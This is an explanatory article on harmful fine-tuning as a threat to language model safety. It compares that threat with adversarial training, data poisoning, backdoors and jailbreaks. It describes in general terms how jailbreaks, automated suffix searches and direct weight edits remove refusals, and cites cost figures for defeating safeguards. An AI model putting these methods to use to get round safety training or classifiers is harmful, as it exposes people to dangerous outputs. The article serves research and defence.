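# Harmful fine-tuning as a threat model for language models, and its relation to jailbreaks and adversarial training

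## How language models are trained to refuse, and how others retrain them

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic first pretrain their chat models on a vast body of text, which gives the models their knowledge, and then use safety training to teach them to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. Many businesses then change the weights again by fine-tuning the finished model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset of their own to fit it to their work. Harmful fine-tuning is fine-tuning that weakens or removes the safety training, whether on purpose or by accident.

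### Pretraining and safety training

In pretraining, the model receives text from websites, books and computer code, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. Over trillions of tokens the model learns grammar, facts, programming and a good deal of chemistry and biology, because these all help it predict the next token. The algorithm doesn't take harmfulness into account, so the model learns from a guide to breaking into computers in the same way as from a cookery book. Developers can filter the text beforehand, but much dangerous knowledge is in ordinary textbooks, alongside the knowledge that makes the model useful.

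A pretrained model continues text, but it does not reliably answer questions and has no particular tendency to refuse them. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, name instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback as the two most common ways of changing this. In instruction tuning, the developer collects requests paired with good answers, with refusals as the answers to harmful requests, and trains the model to reproduce those answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces several answers to one request, people mark the one they prefer, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the main model's weights to make answers that the reward model scores highly more likely. A later variant, direct preference optimisation,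 drops the reward model and trains the main model directly on the comparisons.

Both methods make a refusal such as "I can't help with that" more probable than the harmful answer, but the knowledge behind the harmful answer stays in the weights. In their survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trace the whole problem of harmful fine-tuning to pretraining for this reason. They gave Meta's Llama 2 (the version with 7 billion weights) their own safety training and then fine-tuned it on harmful questions and answers. The model's prediction error also fell on harmful answers that were in neither dataset, which they interpret as old knowledge being revived. That is plausible, but the error would also fall if the model had merely picked up a compliant tone. Better evidence that the knowledge was already there comes from Qi and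 colleagues, who found that a few harmful examples were enough to make a model answer harmful requests of many other kinds. So few examples cannot have taught it the content of all those answers.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse, without changing the model's weights. Unlearning is training meant to remove the dangerous knowledge itself. A typical method makes the model worse at predicting text on a chosen dangerous subject, or scrambles its internal activations on such text, while also training it to maintain its performance on everything else. If unlearning worked perfectly, the model would still lack the dangerous knowledge after an attacker removed its refusals. However, it is difficult to tell whether knowledge has been removed or only hidden well, because a model can fail a test in either case.

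### The fine-tuning objective

Fine-tuning with supplied answers, or supervised fine-tuning, has a short mathematical statement. In the notation of Qi and colleagues, the dataset holds *m* examples, each with a system prompt *s* (standing instructions to the model), a user's message *u* and the answer *a* that the model should give. Training looks for the change in the weights, Δθ, that solves

$$\underset{\Delta\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\left(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\; \theta + \Delta\theta\right)$$

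Here θ stands for the weights of the finished model and *p* for the probability that the model with the new weights gives answer *a* to that prompt. The negative logarithm is large when the probability is small. It is about 4.6 for a probability of 1 in 100 and about 0.7 for 1 in 2. Minimising the sum therefore means finding the weight change that makes the supplied answers as likely as possible. In practice, the algorithm takes a small batch of examples, computes which direction of change would reduce the sum, moves the weights slightly in that direction and repeats.

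The formula also applies to the supervised part of safety training, where the supplied answers are refusals. An outsider who later fine-tunes the model uses the same method as the developer. The sum then covers only the new examples and has no term for preserving earlier refusals, so they persist only as far as training on the new examples doesn't change them.

Besides supervised tuning on example answers, Google Cloud offers customers preference tuning, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement tuning, in which the model generates answers and the customer's own reward functions score them. Google suggests hundreds to thousands of examples for supervised and preference tuning, but only dozens to a few hundred prompts for reinforcement tuning. If a reinforcement dataset contains only prompts and a scoring rule, a provider that screens uploads for harmful answers would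 have no answers to check.

Changing all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory and computing power. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this by training a small add-on. A model stores most of its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each chosen matrix *W* unchanged and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product has the same shape as *W*. When the model runs, it uses *W* + *BA*. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while two thin matrices of width 8 have 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many. The add-on is a small file, so a provider can keep one copy of the large model and a separate add-on for each customer.

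LoRA is now common practice. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* states that the company's service uses it. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes a choice, for models such as Llama 3.1, between LoRA, which is cheaper and needs less data, and full fine-tuning, which can reach higher quality. Attackers can make the same savings with LoRA. Huang and colleagues used it in the Llama 2 experiment both to add the safety training and to weaken it.

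### Two ways to retrain someone else's model

The first way to retrain a model is through a fine-tuning service, where customers upload data and the provider trains and hosts the customised model. On OpenAI's service, the customer uploads a file of at least ten example conversations, picks a base model and a training method, and waits minutes or hours. OpenAI updates the weights, keeps them on its own machines and gives the customer an identifier for calling the new model. Microsoft sets the same minimum of ten examples and advises that so few "isn't enough to noticeably influence model responses". That may be fair for a business task, but it is poor guidance on refusals, which so few examples can noticeably change.

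The second way is to download an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can copy and change, and train it on owned or rented hardware. No provider inspects the data or limits the number of attempts, and the developer cannot recall a copy once it has been downloaded. Some models can be fine-tuned either way. Microsoft's list of tunable models includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and a Qwen model from Alibaba, all of which have downloadable weights. Screening uploads for those models protects the service from hosting a harmful version, but does little to stop a determined person from making one elsewhere.

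The two routes call for different threat models, which state who the attacker is, what they want, what they can access and what resources they have. For the service, Huang and colleagues assume that the customer controls only the data, while the provider can filter the upload and choose the training method and every setting. Real services let customers control some of the settings. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service in 2023, customers could set only the number of passes through the data. Microsoft now also lets them adjust the batch size and the learning rate, which governs how far each step moves the weights.

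Providers usually do not repeat the safety training after every fine-tuning job, and Huang and colleagues give two reasons. The safety dataset is large, so repeating the training for each customer is expensive, and the extra training may make the model worse at the task the customer paid for.

### What the large providers offer in late 2026

OpenAI is ending its fine-tuning service. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start. Since 2 July, those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days have also been unable to start new jobs, and the remaining customers can do so only until 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying model, which is due on 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI had earlier set 23 October 2026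 as the end date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore rerun the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments by Qi and colleagues.

Google has moved the other way, making supervised fine-tuning generally available for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash-Lite on 19 October 2026, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. All four belong to the Flash line of faster, cheaper models. The October and November entries announce several Gemini 4 models but no tuning for any of them. Customers must fine-tune through Google's cloud platform, because the simpler Gemini API lost its last tunable model in May 2025, according to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*.

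In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed the models that customers could fine-tune on Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosting models from many companies. They were Amazon's own Nova models, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and seven Llama models. But Amazon takes no new fine-tuning jobs on models it has moved to "Legacy" status, and by the dates in AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, all seven Llama models are now Legacy or retired. Amazon retired Claude 3 Haiku on 10 September 2026 in the only region where customers could fine-tune it. Nova models are therefore the only text models still open to new fine-tuning jobs, unless Amazon has added others since the summer. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) called Bedrock the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude, so there is probably no public way to fine-tune any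 Claude model today.

Microsoft's list is the broadest, though it dates from May 2026 and may have changed. Besides the open-weight models, it includes GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions, o4-mini for reinforcement tuning only, and GPT-5 in a private preview. Microsoft has also extended training on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for current customers (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, Microsoft's blog), so it may keep offering tuning for OpenAI's older models after OpenAI has stopped.

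Fine-tuning services today mostly offer customers small or ageing models, not the company's best. This makes an attack through a service less dangerous, at least for now. It doesn't reduce the risk from open weights, because a company can't retire a copy that someone has already downloaded.

### Measures of harm and usefulness

To measure the damage, researchers give the model the same set of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and grade its answers. The simplest measure is the attack success rate, the share of requests that get a harmful answer. This rate depends on what the grader counts as success. A lenient grader counts any answer that is not a refusal, even a rambling or useless one.

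Qi and colleagues wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. They had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5 and reported the average, which they call the harmfulness score, and the harmfulness rate, which is the share of answers graded 5. If every answer earned a 4, the average would be 4 but the harmfulness rate would be zero. The survey by Huang and colleagues uses "harmful score" for a different quantity, based on a classifier that labels each output harmful or not harmful.

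Many supposed jailbreaks produce compliant but empty answers, which simple success rates count as successes. StrongREJECT, a benchmark from 2024, addresses this by also scoring the quality of the answer. A grading model first checks whether the answer is a refusal, which scores 0. Otherwise it rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5, and a formula rescales the average of the two ratings to a range from 0 to 1. An answer rated 5 and 3 scores 0.75. An average of 0.5 over a test set is still ambiguous, because the model could have answered half the requests perfectly and refused the rest, or given middling answers to all of them.

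Harm scores alone can mislead, because training that wrecks a model also makes it harmless. Researchers therefore also report utility, which is how well the model performs ordinary tasks. They often measure it with MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 fields, from law to physics. Each question has up to ten options, so guessing scores little more than 10%. The useful figure is the change in score after fine-tuning. If an attack removes refusals without lowering the MMLU-Pro score, it has produced a capable model without safeguards, whereas a drop of twenty points suggests that the model also lost much of its dangerous ability. If a defence causes a large drop, it has made the model less useful to ordinary users.

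Studies of fine-tuning services often also measure the model's accuracy on the customer's own task, because multiple-choice questions do not capture everything a customer pays for. Huang and colleagues had the model label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Its accuracy barely changed as they mixed more harmful data into the training set, so a customer or provider who checked only that task would have noticed nothing wrong.

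## What earlier research on adversarial training and data poisoning found

Long before anyone could fine-tune a chat model, researchers studied how to attack machine learning systems by altering the inputs to a trained model or tampering with its training data. Most of their experiments used small image classifiers, which take the colour values of a picture and return a label such as "cat". Research on harmful fine-tuning takes its main ideas from these experiments, along with some assumptions that fit it less well.

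### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make image classifiers mislabel every picture they tried by making changes that people could hardly see. They used an optimisation algorithm to search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. They altered a varied set of photographs so that AlexNet, a well-known classifier of the time, labelled all of them "ostrich". They called these slightly altered inputs adversarial examples.

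Random noise reduces a network's accuracy much less than adversarial changes do. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise that the digits were hardly readable, and about half were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Adversarial examples computed on one network also caused errors in other networks, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair. An attacker who can't see a model's weights can therefore sometimes prepare the attack on a substitute.

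A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only arithmetic. Take a classifier for colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 inputs, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. The classifier is linear: it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Suppose that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and that the attacker may change each input by at most 8/255, or about 0.031. (Computers usually store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so this is a change of 8 on that scale.)

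To push the score down, the attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one. Each change moves the score by only about 0.0003, but all 3,072 changes push in the same direction:

$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 0.96$$

A picture's score drops from 0.5, which the classifier labels "cat", to −0.46, which it labels "dog". If the attacker instead chose the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.017.

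In general, with *n* inputs, weights of average size *m* and a limit of ε on each change, the attacker can move the score by ε × *m* × *n*. The shift in the score therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though the limit on each change stays the same. A 224-by-224-pixel picture has 49 times as many inputs, so with weights of the same size the score would move by about 47.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave almost linearly over short distances. They tested this with a single-step attack called the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes whether raising each input value would increase or reduce the model's loss (its error on the correct label), then changes every value by the same amount, ε, in the direction that increases the loss. The attack made one network misclassify 89.4% of the MNIST digits, though with a large ε of 0.25, which visibly alters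 the digits but leaves them readable.

They then trained the same kind of network on a mixture of ordinary digits and freshly attacked ones, and the error on attacked digits fell to 17.9%. Training on digits with random noise of the same maximum size did almost nothing, leaving the error between 86% and 90%, so the benefit came from training on changes that an attacker would choose.

### Adversarial training against a bounded attacker

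Adversarial training means training a model on attacks generated against it, so that it learns to withstand them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form. They began by writing down exactly what the attacker may do. For every picture *x* they defined a set *S* of permitted changes, which later researchers often call the perturbation budget. In their main experiment on colour pictures, the budget allowed the attacker to change every colour value by up to 8 out of 255. Training then looks for the weights θ that solve

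$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here *y* is the correct label, δ is the attacker's change and *L* is the loss. The inner part is the attack, which finds the permitted change that makes the loss as large as possible. The outer part is the defence, which chooses weights that keep this worst loss small on average over pictures from the data distribution 𝒟. If the worst loss on a picture is close to zero, no change to it within the budget can fool the model. The formula does not cover changes outside the budget.

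The training loop alternates between attack and defence. The algorithm takes a batch of training pictures and shifts each one by a random amount within the budget. It then computes whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss, moves every value by 2 in that direction, and pulls back any value that is now more than 8 from the original. After seven such steps, it adjusts the weights as in ordinary training, to make the correct label more probable for the attacked picture. The algorithm attacks a picture afresh each time it comes up, because the weights have changed since the last time. This multi-step attack is called projected gradient descent, or PGD.

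Nobody can compute the worst case for a large network, so the method depends on PGD getting close to it. To check this, Mądry and colleagues started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The attacks ended at many different points, but with very similar losses. This suggests that much worse changes are rare or hard to find with gradients, though it can't rule them out.

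They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes such as horses and trucks. Their network reached 95.2% accuracy with normal training. With adversarial training, it scored 87.3% on ordinary pictures and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack.

Later models have done better. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests all entries with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. In spring 2026 the top entry was still a network from 2024, which Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, had trained on 300 million synthetic pictures. The leaderboard gives these figures for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255:

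| Network | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Mądry and colleagues had hoped that robust networks might be within reach. Seven years later, despite a large amount of computing, the best network still failed on about a quarter of these small images under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on varying amounts of data and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at about 90% accuracy under attack. They estimated that matching human performance with current methods would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

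They also showed attacked pictures to people, who classified only about 90% of them correctly. In roughly one case in ten, the attack had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. The study was small, but it shows a weakness in the 8/255 limit, which is meant to ensure that a picture still shows the same thing but sometimes allows changes that alter what it shows.

### The limits of adversarial training

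Robustness to one attack often does not carry over to a stronger one. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained with a large budget against the one-step fast gradient sign method had no robustness to PGD. The networks had learned to handle only the narrow set of pictures that the one-step attack produces. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports the same failure in a network trained on one-step attacks with a budget of 12/255, which had 80.23% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 0.00% under AutoAttack.

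Robustness depends on the attacker's budget as much as on the attack. The accuracy of the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained fell sharply when the changes were slightly larger than those in training. Other kinds of change can even be harder for a robust network than for a normal one. In *RobustBench*, the software package behind the leaderboard, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues compared four CIFAR-10 networks on pictures with heavy artificial fog. The normally trained network got 74.4% right, while three adversarially trained ones got between 22% and 39%. Fog is an unfavourable case, since adversarial training helps on average across the types of damage in that test set. Still, a developer can't assume that a model robust to one kind of change is robust to another.

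Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, and papers on robust models seldom make clear by how much. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with normally trained ones. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures than normal networks of the same or a similar design, and 12.0 points less accurate than the best normal network. On CIFAR-100, the gap to networks of exactly the same design was 14.0 points. The apparent loss of about one point in the leaderboard figures above is an underestimate, because the best robust network is much larger than the normal network and was trained on far more pictures. The best normal network in Bunzel's comparison scores 99.5%.

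The computation required is another obstacle to adversarial training. Each training step needs several extra passes through the network to build the attack, and Bartoldson and colleagues put the computation for a step with a ten-step attack at nine times that of a normal step. This is manageable for small images but a serious burden for a large language model.

### Adversarial training reaches language models

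Text has no obvious counterpart to a limit of 8/255, because the number of words changed doesn't determine how much a sentence's meaning changes. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) therefore let attackers write anything they liked and measured how long each successful attack took.

The researchers, at the nonprofit Redwood Research, chose a simple task. A language model received three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, and the system had to avoid any continuation in which a character was injured. They left the story generator unchanged and trained a separate classifier to block continuations that described injuries. They first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled passages from fan fiction, then put it through three rounds of attack and retraining. In the first round, contractors wrote passages that described injuries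 but that the classifier scored as safe. In the second, OpenAI's GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier still scored as safe. In the third, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements.

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time attackers needed to find a failure. With the tool, contractors took 13 minutes on average against the original classifier and 26 minutes against the final one. Without it, they took 20 and 44 minutes, although the 44-minute figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 31 to 67). The remaining failures also seemed milder. One passage that the original classifier missed made clear that a character had lost a hand, while one that the final classifier missed only implied that someone's father had died.

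This improvement did not reduce ordinary performance. On passages without an attacker, the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injurious continuations. Both classifiers used a very strict threshold, which blocked about a quarter of harmless continuations. Because the generator could try again, human raters found the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones. A chat model that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be much less useful, so the result may not extend to open-ended conversation.

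However, the project failed by the researchers' own standard. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* says they wanted a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injurious continuation. Contractors could still break the final classifier in under half an hour. The researchers used the same tool with different strategies and found more blatant failures than the contractors did, so how robust a model appears depends partly on the skill of the people attacking it.

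The classifier had only 304 million weights, which is tiny by today's standards, so the times in minutes are out of date. Reporting how much effort an attack takes is still useful, and it works even when nobody can precisely define which changes the attacker is allowed to make. All of these methods assume that the attacker controls the input but can't change the weights. Researchers have since adapted adversarial training to attackers who can.

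### Data poisoning

Data poisoning means corrupting a model by tampering with its training data, which an attacker may be able to do even without access to the finished model's inputs. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) points out that the attacker often needs no access to an existing database. Companies that build malware detectors, for instance, collect suspicious files from the internet, where an attacker can leave files for them to find. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) adds that systems that retrain on data gathered during use are also exposed. Its analysis of poisoning assumes that the attacker does not alter the later test inputs.

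Biggio and colleagues attacked support vector machines, an older kind of classifier that draws a boundary between two classes. The attacker adds one point *x*<sub>c</sub>, with a fixed and misleading label *y*<sub>c</sub>, to the training set *D*, and looks for the point that does the most harm:

$$\max_{x_c}\; L_{\text{val}}\left(\theta^{*}\left(D \cup \{(x_c, y_c)\}\right)\right)$$

In this simplified notation, θ* stands for the weights produced by training on the enlarged dataset, and *L*<sub>val</sub> for the model's error on a separate set of examples. Unlike in adversarial training, where the attacker acts after the weights are set, the attacker here acts before training and has to predict how the added data will affect the weights. Biggio and colleagues started with a mislabelled example, then repeatedly calculated and made the small change that would most increase the trained model's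 error.

Biggio and colleagues tested their attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 against 1, with 100 training pictures. In the runs they show, a single crafted picture raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Merely mislabelling a picture did much less damage. The attack assumed that the attacker knew both the learning algorithm and all the training data, which they call generally unrealistic and present as a worst case. One example in a hundred is also a much larger share than an outsider could usually contribute to a big dataset. Even so, the experiment showed that a defender can't judge the danger of corrupted data from its quantity alone.

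### Backdoors

Poisoning that lowers a model's overall accuracy is easy to notice in an ordinary test. A backdoor avoids detection by such a test because it is behaviour, planted in training, that appears only when the input contains a trigger.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a user who pays someone else to train a network or downloads a trained one. The user tests the network on held-out data and rejects it if it performs poorly. A malicious trainer therefore needs a network that passes this test but misbehaves on inputs containing a trigger, a pattern the trainer has chosen. The trainer can add training examples that carry the trigger and a wrong label, change the training settings, or edit the weights by hand.

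In their main demonstration, Gu and colleagues trained a classifier for American road signs to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever it carried a particular sticker. Accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than one percentage point, so a user who did not know about the sticker would have had no reason to reject the network. They then retrained the network to recognise Swedish signs, as an innocent user might. The backdoor partly survived, lowering accuracy by an average of 25% on Swedish signs with the sticker.

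A planted sticker response can outlast retraining, but in harmful fine-tuning a few examples can remove the refusals a model learned in safety training. The difference is probably due to the data. An innocent user's pictures of Swedish signs contain no triggers, so retraining on them does not directly counteract the backdoor, whereas examples of harmful answers directly train the model not to refuse. How long a learned behaviour lasts depends on which behaviour the new data reinforces, so evidence that it survives one kind of retraining is weak evidence that it will survive another.

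### What harmful fine-tuning takes from this work

The idea of a bounded attacker comes from adversarial training. A claim that a model is robust means little until the developer states which attacks it covers, and the set *S* defines those attacks exactly. For harmful fine-tuning, the equivalent set contains datasets and training runs, with limits on the number of examples, the number of training steps or the money spent. A defence that held against the most damaging dataset of a thousand examples would also prevent accidental harm from any thousand examples that a well-meaning customer uploaded.

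The limit itself is harder to justify, though. For images, limiting pixel changes to 8/255 roughly reflects what people can see. Nothing comparable restricts how long someone can train an open-weight model on their own hardware, so any limit there is an estimate of the attacker's money, data and skill. But the provider of a fine-tuning service can enforce the limit it assumes by capping dataset size or the number of training steps.

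Research on data poisoning showed that an attacker can change a model's behaviour through its training examples alone, and research on backdoors showed that the altered model can still pass ordinary tests. Biggio and colleagues considered an outsider who slips bad examples into someone else's data, while Gu and colleagues considered a dishonest trainer who deceives a user. On a fine-tuning service, by contrast, the trainer is honest and the customer, who controls the entire dataset, may be the attacker. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can do everything the dishonest trainer could, including editing the weights directly.

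This reversal means the provider has to test the model for damage. The user in *BadNets* wants a sound model and has a reason to look for faults, but a customer who fine-tunes a model to remove its refusals wants the fault, so the customer's checks offer no protection. The earlier threat model still applies when an honest customer trains on data collected from strangers, some of whom may have planted harmful examples in it.

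## How retraining a model differs from jailbreaking it with a prompt

An attacker who cannot retrain a model can still try to jailbreak it, which requires only a chat window. Jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks can produce the same harmful answer, but they call for different defences because a jailbreak changes only the prompt, while fine-tuning changes the model. It is less clear whether they exploit different weaknesses.

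### Why jailbreaks work

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) attribute jailbreaks to two failures of safety training. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. If a prompt includes a harmless-looking instruction to begin the answer agreeably, the model's training in following instructions makes it likely to do so. A refusal then becomes unlikely, because in ordinary text people seldom agree to something and then immediately refuse.

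The second failure is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining includes far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model has many abilities that the refusal examples don't cover. For instance, it may have learned from the web to read an encoding that programmers use, while all its refusal examples were in plain language. The model can then understand a harmful request in that encoding but has not learned to refuse it.

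Wei and colleagues tested about 30 prompting methods, most of them built on these two ideas, against OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests based on the two companies' safety tests. Replacing the agreeable opening with a neutral greeting cut that method's success on GPT-4 from 22% to 6%, which supports the first explanation. Encoded requests worked 34% of the time on GPT-4 and 38% on Claude. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them, so in this case the stronger models' ability made them more vulnerable. Most methods worked on fewer than half the requests, but for every request at least one method worked on each model.

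Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack failed on it, but several other methods worked. Claude v1.3 is long out of date, but the pattern has lasted. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that techniques a model withstands one at a time can succeed in combination.

Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would solve neither problem. Competing objectives come from the training method, which penalises a model for drifting far from its pretrained behaviour even during safety training. Mismatched generalisation may get worse with size, because each new ability is another one that safety training has to cover. Their evidence was indirect, because they could not inspect the weights of either model.

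### Searching for jailbreaks automatically

People wrote most early jailbreaks by hand. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, automated the work. Their algorithm leaves the harmful request *u* as it is and looks for a suffix *z*, a string of tokens to add after it, that solves

$$\min_{z}\; -\log p\left(a^{*} \mid s,\, u \oplus z;\; \theta\right)$$

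Here *a*\* is an opening that agrees to the request, *s* is the system prompt and ⊕ means joining two texts. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the same quantity for its supplied answers, but by adjusting the weights θ on fixed prompts, whereas this search adjusts only the prompt.

A prompt is much harder to adjust than a model's weights, because a weight can be changed by a tiny amount in whichever direction helps, while a token can only be swapped for another token. The algorithm therefore uses gradients to list promising swaps, tries a sample of them, keeps the best and repeats. Computing gradients requires access to the weights, so Zou and colleagues ran the search on small open-weight models and then tried the resulting suffixes on commercial ones. The suffixes worked for up to 84% of requests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1% on Claude. Those models are now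 outdated, but the method remains a standard test.

### Where defences against prompts stand

Some providers no longer rely only on the model's refusals. In January 2025 Anthropic described a system with two classifiers outside the model, one checking the user's prompt and the other checking the answer as it appears. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that the company trained both on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and prohibited content. A jailbreak then has to get past the model's refusals and both classifiers. The system needed 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

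Attackers got round this first version by splitting or disguising a request so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful by itself. The next version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), uses a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. To save computation, a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations, screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a check that uses more computation. The new system flags 0.05% of traffic. People paid to attack it spent more than 1,700 hours without finding a prompting strategy that got answers to all eight test questions, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. An attacker might be content with fewer or less detailed answers. Experts working outside the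 paid programme broke an intermediate version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Outside testers report that progress against jailbreaks varies greatly between developers. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. But AISI found universal jailbreaks, techniques that work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested. In a talk that month, *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies (2025) said that a jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours, while one for other harmful content took ten minutes. A model's general capability was only weakly related to its resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097), which fits the view that scale alone doesn't help. In February 2026, AISI announced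 an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

In the most recent comparison of jailbreaking costs, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, tested four leading models in July 2026 on chemical, biological and cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while the testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. The $14,000 figure is a minimum for someone who follows FAR.AI's search procedure, so a better procedure could lower it. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the paper behind the ranking, reports that searches guided by experts found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks in the two weaker models as random searches did.

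### The two attacks compared

Fine-tuning through a service and fine-tuning downloaded weights differ so much that each needs its own column.

| | Jailbreak of a hosted model | Fine-tuning through a service | Fine-tuning of downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | During a conversation | Before use, in a training job | Before use, on the attacker's hardware |
| How long it lasts | One conversation | Until the provider withdraws the model | Indefinitely |
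| Who can get harmful answers | People who use the jailbreak | Anyone who uses the tuned model | Anyone with a copy |
| What the provider can see | Every prompt and answer | The training data, the tuned model and its traffic | Nothing |
| Can the provider patch it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Do outside classifiers apply? | Yes | Yes, if the provider runs them | Only if the attacker runs them |

A retrained model keeps its new behaviour, so nobody has to attack it again. If a company accidentally weakens its customer-service model's refusals when fine-tuning it, the model may give harmful answers to people who ask for them without using a jailbreak. Jailbreaks have no real counterpart to this accident, so a threat model that lists only deliberate attackers will cover most jailbreaks but miss accidental fine-tuning failures.

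If an attack costs *F* to find and *c* per use, each of *n* harmful answers costs *F*/*n* + *c*. A universal jailbreak that costs $300 to find adds 30 cents to each of 1,000 answers, and the attacker has to pay to find another whenever the provider blocks it. Changing the weights can be much cheaper. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) removed refusals from a 70-billion-weight model by editing the weights directly, using less than $5 of computation. That adds less than half a cent to each of 1,000 answers, and nobody can block the edited copy.

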